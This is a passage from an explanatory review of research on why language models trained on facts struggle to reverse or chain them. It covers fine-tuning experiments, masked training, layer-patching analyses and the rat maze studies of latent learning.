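The reversed comparisons are a useful check on the celebrity result because they don't involve choosing a name. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the same sentence with "more". Having the data in the input helped less on this test, so the celebrity result probably overstates that advantage. But the nonsense words may also have made the test harder, since the model did much worse with the data in its input when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

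In the syllogism test, each training example contained two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model then had to pick the valid conclusion about troff and yomp from six possibilities. Fine-tuning produced some correct conclusions, but Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these could come from word association. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" just because the words go together. The same association gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism, such as when "all" becomes "some".

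The hierarchy was a more realistic test. It contained 110 real categories of animals and objects, each of which inherited the properties of the categories above it. The researchers replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony", and wrote the facts as short encyclopedia-style articles. For a held-out category, the articles gave only its parent category, and the model had to work out everything that followed from that. If the only fact given about gruds was that they are abmes, the model should conclude that gruds are rony, because abmes are. The wrong options were hard to eliminate because they were true of something else in the hierarchy. Having the articles in the input gave almost no advantage on these questions, so a memory that returned the articles might not have helped this model much either.

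Fine-tuned models answered some reversed questions about the hierarchy correctly, although they had failed on reversed questions about the celebrities. The articles often contained another way to reach the same conclusion, such as an associative cue. Chaudhry and colleagues later separated reversals that can be answered in another way from strict reversals, which cannot. Strict reversals remained much harder after fine-tuning than when the data was in the input, even for models the researchers had trained to reason before answering.

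Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of procedures, using invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, such as one that turned "sin" into "meep". With only a few examples, the model did better when they were in its input than when it was fine-tuned on them, but fine-tuning caught up as the number of examples grew. The fine-tuned model also handled new combinations of rules about as well as familiar ones. This suggests that a model can learn a reusable procedure through gradient descent if it has enough examples, even if it has trouble using a single fact learned that way to answer a new question.

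The advantage of putting data in the input rather than fine-tuning on it also depends on the model and on what else the input contains. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on some tests, including the syllogisms, with the data in its input than after fine-tuning. With the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues included only one document in eight, partly because long inputs caused interference. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models combining two premises in their input tend to guess at random when it also contains distracting premises. A system that retrieves past experiences would therefore need to be selective. When Lampinen and colleagues added inferences written by a model to the training data, fine-tuning improved greatly and often did better than putting the data in the input.

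### Combining two separately learned facts

Reversal involves a single fact, but Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models could combine two. They invented 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the chains, the training data included this combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw the two facts only in separate documents. With 30 paraphrases of each item, the training set had 68,580 questions and answers.

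The researchers fine-tuned four models that were current at the time, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models where this could be measured, the correct city was no more likely than an answer taken at random from another question. Training on 450 worked examples had not helped the models with the other chains.

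Llama 3 did better when both facts appeared in the same training document. That isn't necessarily evidence of reasoning, since a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can teach a direct link between them. The model also did better when both facts were in its input, mixed in with ten unrelated chains.

Balesni and colleagues then replaced one of the invented facts with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. The model had already learned in pre-training who created Scala. Across 17 small datasets, it recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real facts about 65% of the time. Without writing out any reasoning, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts. No training document connected the fictional person with Scala's creator,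 so the model must have combined the facts internally.

The failure has recurred in newer models. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) reran the half-invented test and found that Llama 3 8B answered 17% of the combined questions correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 11%. They answered 67% and 66% when asked only the real half. Shi also changed facts about real people. For instance, a model was taught that someone was now a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. Three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, including Qwen3 8B from 2025, each answered about 30% of these questions correctly, and a 14-billion-weight model answered 38%. All these models are far smaller than current frontier models, but the larger one did only modestly better.

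Shi then added a term to the training loss that changed how the network represented the new fact. On the half-invented test, accuracy rose to 49% for Llama 3 and 41% for Qwen2.5, with no two-step questions in the training data. Much of this failure therefore comes from how fine-tuning ordinarily stores a fact, and a different way of storing facts in the weights might remove some of the need for a separate episodic memory.

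### Successes with facts from scattered documents

Other experiments have found that models can do much more with training information than repeat it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, called this out-of-context reasoning, because the relevant text is not in the model's input. In one of their tests, described in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), they fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German.

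In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) spread the evidence more thinly across documents. In one of their five tasks, the training documents gave partial clues to the identity of an unnamed city, but no single document was enough to identify it. The fine-tuned model could state that the city was Paris and use this to answer further questions. In another task, a model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. A model trained on pairs of numbers *x* and *f*(*x*) could define the function *f* and calculate its inverse. The models did this with no examples in the input and without writing out any reasoning.

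Later experiments found similar effects in models' behaviour. Models trained to choose the risky option in a series of decisions could then describe themselves as risk-takers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then generally acted as if it were living in the nineteenth century. According to Lampinen and colleagues, *Programming by Backprop* (Cook and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can learn a function's code in training and later carry out the function without seeing the code.

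These results show that fine-tuning can teach a model to do more than repeat its training text. Lampinen and colleagues accept that the results resemble latent learning, but note that success rates are usually low. They also propose that associative cues explain many cases in which models generalise without the original text.

### Can associations explain the successes?

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how far models can generalise by association. They taught five open models where fictional people lived and, for 20% of those people, which language they spoke. The models then had to predict the language of everyone else. They did this very well when the pairings were real, such as Paris and French. The researchers repeated the experiment with pairings that have no causal basis, such as a person's country and the programming language they use.

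Huang and colleagues measured success by the rank of the correct answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the best. The average rank was between 0 and 0.13 on the real pairing, and between 0.15 and 4.55 on the made-up ones. A model that ranked the five programming languages above the other candidates, but in random order, would average 2. The models did better than that in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and made-up pairing, though sometimes only slightly. They had often learned to infer one fact about a person from another with no logical connection between the two. Huang and colleagues call the made-up inferences hallucinations. That is a little harsh, since the training data contained no exceptions to the pairings, but the experiment does show that a model can make a correct inference without understanding why it is correct.

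In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues tested how associations affect reversals. They trained small models from scratch on a larger version of the nonsense hierarchy, with 1,100 entities and 64 options for each question. The models did fairly well on reversed facts when associations could help pick out the right answer. They did worse when the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, and so had similar associations. This supports the researchers' explanation, but part of the drop could have another cause, because similar options also make a question harder for a model with partial knowledge of the fact itself.

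Simple associations can't explain all of these results. In the half-invented test, the fictional person was linked to the creator of Scala only through Scala, yet Llama 3 answered some of the questions correctly. Identifying Paris from scattered clues also requires more than one familiar association.

These successes also differ from the reversal curse in that none required a model to start at the end of one particular fact and recover the beginning. A model that speaks German as Pangolin starts from the chatbot's name and recalls what followed it in training. The question about Scala also starts from the person and goes forwards through both facts. The clues to Paris, the coin flips and the pairs of numbers all involve a pattern supported by many documents, and gradient descent is good at learning such patterns. Calculating the inverse of *f* resembles a reversal, but a model that has recognised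 a familiar function can use what it already knew about inverting it.

### Whether fine-tuning resembles pre-training

Nearly all of these experiments briefly train a finished model on a small number of facts. In pre-training, most facts appear in many different texts over a much longer period, and the model usually goes through further training afterwards. It could therefore store those facts in a more usable form.

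Some evidence suggests that these failures are not limited to fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues point to work by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), who trained models from scratch on invented data and also found a complete failure to reverse facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models combine facts by training a small network from scratch on symbolic facts and two-step questions about some of them. The network learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step in other training questions. If it had learned the second fact only in isolation, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

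This may explain why Llama 3 had some success with Scala but none with Russ and Hay. Ordinary text often refers to a thing indirectly and then says something about it, so pre-training could have given the model practice in using facts about Scala as a second step. The model had no such practice with the invented facts about Hay. If this explanation is right, facts from pre-training are easier to use because they appear in more varied texts, and a fine-tuning experiment with uniform sentences will underestimate what pre-trained models can do.

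Before the facts were changed in Shi's experiment, the three smaller models answered 51–54% of the two-step questions from what they had learned in pre-training. Afterwards they answered about 30%. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the method of training, because the new facts contradicted old ones, which may have interfered, and the models could have read the answers to some of the original two-step questions in pre-training.

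The order of training may matter as well. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a two-layer network on sentence-like sequences about 256 subjects. It learned the facts but could use hardly any of them in a new format, a bare list similar to "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon". After the researchers fine-tuned it on lists about half the subjects, it could also complete lists about the other half. The facts about that other half were already in the weights, and fine-tuning made them accessible.

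In most experiments with invented facts, the model learns the facts last, so it gets no later training that could make them accessible in this way. Berglund and colleagues included celebrities described in both orders, and Balesni and colleagues included 450 worked chains, but their models trained on these while still learning the other facts. The new list format also kept the subject before its attribute, so the same remedy might not work for reversals. A closer test would put invented facts into the pre-training data of a large model, in one order only, and test them in reverse after the model's usual later training.

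## Mathematical analyses and inspections of the network

Fine-tuning experiments show that a model trained on a fact in one direction usually fails to answer the reverse question, but they do not show what happened in its weights. To study this, some researchers simplify a network until they can calculate exactly what training does to it. Others record the internal activity of a full-sized network, or alter that activity and see whether the answer changes.

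### A table of four names

Imagine a model that consists of a single table. It knows four names, A, B, C and D, and *W*[cue, answer] is its score for giving a particular answer to a particular cue. The softmax function turns each row of scores into probabilities:

*p*(answer | cue) = exp *W*[cue, answer] / Σ exp *W*[cue, *n*], summed over the four names *n*

If every score starts at zero, every answer has a probability of 0.25. Now train the model on "A then B", with the loss −log *p*(B | A). The gradient is −0.75 for the cell *W*[A, B] and +0.25 for each of the other three cells in row A. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 raises *W*[A, B] to 0.75 and lowers the others to −0.25, so that

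*p*(B | A) = *e*^0.75 / (*e*^0.75 + 3*e*^−0.25) ≈ 0.48

The loss doesn't depend on row B, so row B hasn't changed and *p*(A | B) is still 0.25. A second step raises *p*(B | A) to about 0.65 and again leaves *p*(A | B) unchanged.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* proves that, as training continues indefinitely, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability stays at one divided by the number of words in the model's vocabulary. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) had already proved a similar result for a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In its experiments, transformers with several layers also failed on reversals, even though their training data included other pairs in both directions.

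A real network represents each name as a vector, a list of numbers, and processes all the vectors with the same weights instead of having a separate cell for every pair of names. In a simple version, the score for answer *y* after cue *c* is *y* · *Mc*, where *M* is the matrix of shared weights. Training on "A then B" changes *M*, which affects the scores for every cue whose vector overlaps with A's.

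If the vectors don't overlap, this model behaves exactly like the table. If instead every vector has length 1, every pair has a dot product of 0.5, and *M* starts at zero, the same training step raises *p*(B | A) to 0.35 but lowers *p*(A | B) to 0.23. Only B itself becomes more likely after cue B, because the model has learned to favour B after anything that resembles A. Shared representations therefore allow training on a forward fact to affect the answer to the reverse question, but whether they help depends on how the vectors are arranged and what else is in the training data.

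The table also shows why researchers can disagree about whether a backward fact is stored. The information is there, because anyone who could read the whole table would find A by looking down column B for the highest score. But the model answers cue B by reading along row B, which is blank. Given a list of options, as in the multiple-choice test of Calderon and colleagues, it could check each option's row.

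### Sentences that contain no new facts

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a case in which shared weights do help. They analysed a one-layer transformer trained on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". They proved that it gives every candidate wife the same score when asked for Bob's wife. They also proved that the right answer gets the highest score when the training data includes examples that map each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", even though these examples contain no information about who is married to whom.

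The proof relies on a known tendency of gradient descent. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and in this network gradient descent heads towards one with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours matrices built from a few repeated patterns. A table for a single couple illustrates the idea, with Alice and Bob as both the cues and the answers. The marriage fact requires a 1 in the cell from Alice to Bob. The identity examples require a 1 from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. Nothing in the data constrains the cell from Bob to Alice. If that cell holds 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, and if it holds 1, the norm is 2, the smallest possible. The cheapest way to store the marriage and the two identities therefore also stores the reverse fact. Without the identities, the cheapest choice is to leave the cell at 0. (The theorem itself only requires each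 correct answer to beat the others by a margin.)

Ma and colleagues made strong assumptions: they fixed the attention so that the network always gives equal weight to the name and the relation, and they set the vector for "wife" to be exactly the negative of the vector for "husband". They defend the second assumption with the familiar finding that the word vectors for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" land near "queen". But it builds the inverse relationship between "husband" and "wife" into the network from the start. The proof therefore explains how a reverse fact could get into the weights, but not how a model learns what the reverse of a relation is.

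The researchers also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 couples made by pairing names at random. When trained on the forward facts alone, the model answered almost none of the reverse questions, but with the added sentences it answered about 50%. Results for parents and children were similar. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work in this model, so the researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead. They got the best results by repeating each forward fact six times.

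The rewritten sentence trains the model to answer a "wife" question with "Alice". If the model represents "Alice's husband" and "Bob" in similar ways, it can then give the same answer when asked about Bob's wife. This is real generalisation, since no training example pairs a question about Bob with the answer "Alice". But developers would need to write such sentences for every relation that users might reverse, and they could just add the reversed facts instead.

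The model also learned a competing tendency to copy the last name mentioned in the question, so it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. This is the same mistake as in the example with overlapping vectors. Within a few training steps, the model made it almost every time. The error rate fell to about 10% over the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again, reaching about 60% with the plain identity sentences.

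Accuracy on reverse questions depended heavily on details that the theory leaves out. The proof treats each name as a single token. When Ma and colleagues used single-token numbers as names, accuracy was nearly 100%, but with three-token names, such as "Catalina", it fell to 10%. It also varied from 12% to 55% with the strength of weight decay, a training setting that pulls all weights towards zero.

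### Training a network to fill in blanks

Another approach changes what the network has to predict. In masked training, some of the tokens in a text are hidden, and the network predicts them from the text on both sides. "Plato taught Aristotle" can become "____ taught Aristotle", so the network has to predict "Plato" when it can see "Aristotle". This fills in the cell in the table of names that ordinary training leaves at zero. Masked diffusion language models, such as LLaDA and Dream, are trained this way. They generate text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several passes.

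This explains how such a model could complete "____ taught Aristotle", but not how it could complete "Aristotle was a pupil of ____", where the blank is on the other side of the name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* offers an explanation for a one-layer model. When B is visible, its contribution to the score of A at a blank is

*α* · *Y*[A, B]

where *Y*[A, B] is the stored link from B to A, and *α* is the amount of attention that the blank pays to B. In most modern designs, the positions of the words affect *α* but not *Y*. Training with the blank on the left therefore strengthens a link that is also available with the blank on the right, provided that the blank still attends to B. The paper proves that a small training step on the forward sentence reduces the loss on the reverse one, if one considers only the change to this stored link.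 It also proves, under an idealised assumption about the vectors, that the attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together.

The researchers tested this with pairs of letters, such as "d" and "D", which always appeared in that order during training, surrounded by filler tokens. When the order was reversed, a one-layer masked model recovered "d" from "D" 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length. A one-layer autoregressive model trained on the same data never did. The position encoding method also affected accuracy as the theory predicts. In ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored link and 43.1% with RoPE, the most common modern method. It was 99.8% with ALiBi, under which the attention scores for the two arrangements differ only by a constant.

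These letter pairs are an easy test because the letters in each pair have no relation to each other. A model that ignored their order would get every question right. The analysis doesn't explain how a model could learn the inverse of a relation such as "taught".

Larger models gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned five of them on facts from T-REx, a collection of statements about named things, in one direction only:

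| Model | Design | Trained direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Autoregressive | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Autoregressive | 100% | 0% |

On facts about parents and children, the masked models answered 44–54% of the reverse questions and the others at most 16%. The five models also differ in their original training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the design the way the one-layer experiment can. Dream started out as an autoregressive model, which may be why it did worse than LLaDA on T-REx.

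Masked models still fail on some reversals. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can represent a reverse fact from whether it can retrieve that fact when asked a particular question. If researchers edit the weights to change a fact, the model may give the new version when asked the forward question but not when asked the reverse question.

### One fact, two entries

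Coda-Forno and colleagues studied what masked training changes inside a network. They compared ordinary training with masked training and with a hybrid for autoregressive models, in which each example contains a passage with blanks followed by the complete passage. The models saw many facts in both directions, so they had a chance to learn how reversal works. The researchers then tested them on facts they had seen in one direction only. Ordinary training left accuracy near zero, while the other methods gave these results:

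| Test | Masked training | Hybrid | Either method, if the tested name is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

As the last column shows, success depended on whether training had hidden the word the model later had to produce. A network does not learn to produce a word just by reading it. For a fact "A is B", the answer to the reverse question is A. When training hid other words but never A, both kinds of model failed every reverse question, although they had seen A and B together many times and the masked model could attend to words on both sides. In another experiment, training never hid B, and the masked model could not complete even the forward sentence, although B had been visible at every step.

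The two methods used different models on the last two tests (BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and Gemma 3, with 4 billion), so the table doesn't show which method is better.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the network's internal activity when it predicted B from A with its activity when it predicted A from B. The two patterns should be similar if the network stored one fact that it could use in either direction. They remained far apart, and in the masked model they were about as different as the patterns for unrelated facts. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the differences between patterns, to test whether the change from a fact to its reverse had a recognisable form. In the hybrid model, the classifier could not distinguish this change from the change to an unrelated fact. The network seems to have stored the reverse direction separately instead of deriving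 it from the forward one, although the classifier could have missed a nonlinear link between the two.

The successful models had learned more than a loose association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never answered "femp" when asked to complete "glon are more dangerous than ____".

These findings are consistent with the theory of masked diffusion on this point, because the theory also implies two entries for each fact. In the theory, two arrangements of a sentence share a stored link, but in both of them the model predicts A from B. Predicting B from A uses a different cell, *Y*[B, A]. The theory does not explain why hiding A alone during training was not enough for reliable reversals in the masked model, which also needed some examples with B hidden.

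### Facts in the wrong layers

Models may fail to chain two facts for a different reason. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models could recall at most 6% of a sample of the facts. In one example, a model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to name a drug that targets genes expressed in the embryo.

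Qwen-2.5-7B could repeat 99.6% of the biomedical facts, but answered only 12.4% of the questions that required chaining facts together. Larger models and models trained on more facts did little better. When the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on the facts for one question at a time, it memorised them after an average of 11 passes through the data. It learned to combine them in only a third of the runs, after about 17 passes.

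Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching to find where the facts were. At each layer, a transformer computes a vector for every token from the vectors at the layer below. The researchers ran the model on a chaining question and recorded the vector for the name in the question at one layer. They then reran the question, replaced the name's vector at a different layer with the recorded one, and let the model finish. They repeated this for every pair of layers. Because self-patching moves information within the model without adding any, a corrected answer means that the necessary information was already in the model, but in a layer where the rest of the computation couldn't use it.

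With the best pair of layers for each question, accuracy in Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. On the academic facts it rose from 6.8% to 31.0%, and accuracy at least doubled for all six models on both databases. The vectors that helped most came from early or late layers and were moved to the middle. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores facts where the model can repeat them, but that the facts often don't reach the middle layers, where the model combines them. Once the model can repeat a fact, the loss is close to zero, so there is little gradient left to change the weights.

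They also followed the process during training. In 26 runs in which Llama-3.1-8B eventually learned to chain its facts, self-patching could already produce the right answer in 73% of cases at the moment of memorisation, compared with 12% without it. The usable information was therefore usually present before the model could use it unaided.

### How much does self-patching recover?

The figure of 50.4% is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layers after seeing which ones worked. A question counted as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer. Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 layers, which gives 1,296 possible pairs for each question, so some of the successes could be luck.

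Dai and colleagues checked for this by inserting a vector from an unrelated question, which gave 19.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. But this control always put the vector back into the layer it came from, so it had far fewer chances to succeed by luck. Other checks are more convincing. On questions the model had failed, patching the relevant name's tokens restored 64% of answers, compared with 14% for tokens at random positions. The layer pairs that worked were also similar across questions. When the researchers took the vector from the simple question used in training instead of the chaining question, nearly the same pairs worked, with a correlation of 0.80. Luck would not produce such a regular pattern, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

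A fairer test would choose the layers on some questions and measure accuracy on others. Serval (2026) took this precaution in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, a related study of image-recognition networks. For each of several actions, such as enlarging or shifting an object, Serval fitted a rule that predicts how the action changes the network's internal vectors. Chaining two rules should then predict how much the order of the actions matters. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting that order makes no difference. For enlarging and shifting in one network, rules fitted to unaltered images scored −0.43, while rules fitted to a mixture of unaltered and already altered images scored 0.65. A rule that works well on its own can fail as a second step because it was not fitted to the output of a first step. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with symbolic facts,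 described in the previous section, points to a similar cause.

Dai and colleagues also turned their diagnosis into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation, which uses the same pair of layers for every question. It adds a term to the ordinary loss *L*:

*L* + *λ* · ‖*h*(middle) − *h*(late)‖² / ‖*h*(late)‖²

Here *h* is the vector for the name at the given layer, and *λ* sets the strength of the new term. The method holds the late vector fixed, so training pulls the middle vector towards it. Training includes no chaining questions, and the model requires no patching afterwards.

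| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Accuracy on chaining improved in all 12 paired runs, and the models still recalled about 98% of the facts. The researchers picked the layers in a pilot on Qwen-2.5-3B, so its score may be slightly inflated, but the other models used the same relative depths without a new search. These gains support the idea that the location of a fact matters, but they are far smaller than the gain from self-patching, which took Qwen-2.5-3B to 54.2%. Either a single pair of layers doesn't suit most questions, or the search over all pairs exaggerates how much a model could recover.

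### Other explanations for failed chains

An earlier paper, *Hopping Too Late* (2024), reported that copying a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one often corrected the model's answer to a two-step question it had got wrong. The paper suggested that the model works out the intermediate answer only after the computation has passed the layers that hold the second fact. This can't be the whole explanation for the fine-tuned models, because Dai and colleagues found that moving vectors from early layers to middle layers also helped.

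*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) provides separate evidence that middle layers matter. It traced which parts of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, contributed to its answers on 100 two-step questions. Early layers retrieved the individual facts, and middle layers 17 to 22 were also active, possibly because they combined those facts. Common methods for editing a model's facts change the early layers, which could explain why an edited fact often fails to carry over to questions that combine it with another.

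In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that models work through the steps in order. They decoded the internal vectors of Llama 3 8B into words while it answered questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions, the final answer became readable at around layer 4 on average, before the first intermediate answer, which appeared between layers 5 and 6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers pick out the answer. The model would then fail a multi-step question when it recalls a fact too weakly or doesn't extract it, even if it can state every fact separately. When Llama 3 8B knew every individual fact, it still failed on 41% of two-step questions and 59% of four-step questions.

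If this account is right, self-patching might work by strengthening a weak signal instead of sending it to the right place. But Liu and colleagues did not find the reversed order in two-step questions, the kind Dai and colleagues used, so each account could be correct for different questions.

### Measuring information in the weights and in the input

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare fine-tuning with in-context learning without looking at individual layers. They measure the benefit of new data in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the cost is −log₂ *p*, so raising *p* from 1/4 to 1/2 saves one bit. They prove that, wherever the data is held, the average saving is

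bits stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, for instance by showing it what form the answers take. Even examples with random labels can provide this benefit. Decoding loss is how far the model's answers fall short of the best answers possible from what is stored.

In these terms, the reversal failure in the table of four names is a decoding loss. The table as a whole contains the information about which name goes with B, but the rule for producing answers doesn't use it. The chaining failures are also decoding losses, because the weights contain both facts. Increasing the amount of information the weights can hold therefore might not fix either failure.

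Capacity still limits what each method can do. A transformer's input keeps everything that fits in the context window and loses the rest. Fine-tuning can store at most the number of trained weights times the bits in each, and if it trains all the weights, the new information shares that space with what the model learned in pre-training. When all the data fits in the window, fine-tuning can beat in-context learning by at most the model's decoding loss in context.

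Chlon and Huang tested these limits on a transformer with 104,194 weights, trained to solve small regression problems from examples. When all the examples fitted in its window, in-context learning beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query. Fine-tuning on so few examples made the predictions worse. When the window held eight examples, fine-tuning did better once there were 128 training examples. With 1,024 examples, the improvement was 10.7 bits, close to the maximum of 11.5 possible for any method.

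Chlon and Huang found that GPT-2 learned less from text in its input than from fine-tuning on the same text. They gave it four passages of Shakespeare, which fitted easily in its window, but a version fine-tuned on those passages predicted new ones better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. They attribute the gap to prior repair, a correction to the model's prior that GPT-2 failed to make from its input. GPT-2 is an old, small model, and predicting Shakespeare's style is different from recalling a fact, but the result shows that the usefulness of retrieved text depends on how well the model can use what is in its input.

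The capacity limits also assume that the model's memory is fixed before the question arrives. An episodic memory can instead use the question to select a few items from a store much larger than the window. This could avoid most of the loss from a small window, if the system selects the right items.

### Repairing the weights or bypassing them

If moving a vector inside a network makes a fact usable, the network did not need to see the fact again, and part of the failure lies in how the weights route information. An external memory avoids this problem by putting the original text back into the input, so that it passes through every layer. But the weights do not change, and the model will fail on the same question whenever retrieval misses the text. Changes to training could fix the routing itself, without retrieval, though self-distillation has so far repaired only a small part of the fault.

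Reasoning is another way to work around this problem. When Dai and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-7B to write out two steps before answering, it got 39.0% of the chaining questions right without help in choosing layers, compared with 50.4% for the best self-patching. Writing down the gene's name puts the result of the first step back into the input, so the early layers can process it for the second step.

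The case for an episodic memory is stronger for reversals, which Dai and colleagues did not test. If ordinary training never creates a backward entry, there may be nothing useful to move. Masked training can create one, but the model has to be trained differently. Adding sentences to the training data, as Ma and colleagues did, requires someone to anticipate the relation. Storing a copy of "Plato taught Aristotle" avoids both requirements, and a search for "Aristotle" would find it.

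Chaining is harder for a memory that searches by similarity to the question. To answer the question about the embryo, the system has to find the sentence that links Mecasermin to IGFBP3, and that sentence doesn't mention embryos.

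## Studies of memory in animals and people

Psychologists have argued for decades about what rats learned in the original maze experiments on latent learning. Researchers have revised complementary learning systems theory since its publication in 1995.

### Rats that explored without a reward

In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett ran three groups of hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end from the first day, and its errors fell steadily. The other two groups ate only in their home cages until Blodgett began putting food in the maze, on the third day for one group and the seventh for the other. These rats hardly improved until they first found food, but their errors dropped sharply on the runs just after that.

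In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food in the maze, one never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day. On day 11, the third group was still making about as many errors as the rats that never found food. On day 12, after one meal in the maze, it did about as well as the rats that had found food every day. A rat can't learn 14 turns from one meal, so these rats must have learned most of them earlier.

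Tolman thought the rats had built a cognitive map, a representation of which places lead to which, and began to use it once they had a reason to. A rat in an empty maze gains nothing by learning the shortest route, just as a language model training on "Plato taught Aristotle" gains nothing by learning to name Aristotle's teacher. The rat can still use what it learned, which the model usually can't do. Lampinen and colleagues later built a simulated maze on the same plan to test artificial agents.

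### Maps, habits and dead ends

Tolman argued against stimulus–response theories, in which learning strengthens the connection between what an animal senses and what it does. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a favourite analogy of these theorists, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Some of them held that an animal learns only when it receives reinforcement, such as food. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to the common claim that the maze experiments had refuted this view. He argued that the experiments did not settle whether learning needs reinforcement, and that behavioural theories could explain the results.

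Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, describes one such explanation, by Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale. Suppose that unrewarded rats develop a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct path than of entering dead ends, perhaps because dead ends confine them. In this theory, the strength of a response is the habit multiplied by the animal's drive. The advantage of the correct path is therefore

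drive × (habit for the correct path − habit for the dead end)

Drive multiplies the strength of a habit, so if two habits have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, the stronger one's advantage is only 0.1 when the drive is 1, but 0.4 when the drive is 4. Once a rat has found food, the maze adds to its drive, so a small preference quickly becomes a large one and the rat's errors drop suddenly, even though it has no map of the maze.

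Philip Jensen tested whether the effect depended on dead ends. In the first experiment, some rats explored a maze with dead ends for six hours over two days, while others stayed in a smaller maze. When Jensen put food in the larger maze, the explorers did better. But exploring gave no detectable advantage when he blocked the dead ends during exploration, so that rats could only walk the correct route, or when he used a maze with many routes and no dead ends. Jensen concluded that the explorers in the first experiment had mainly learned to avoid dead ends. The other two results are weaker evidence, because the groups were small and a map may be of little use in a maze where many routes lead to the food.

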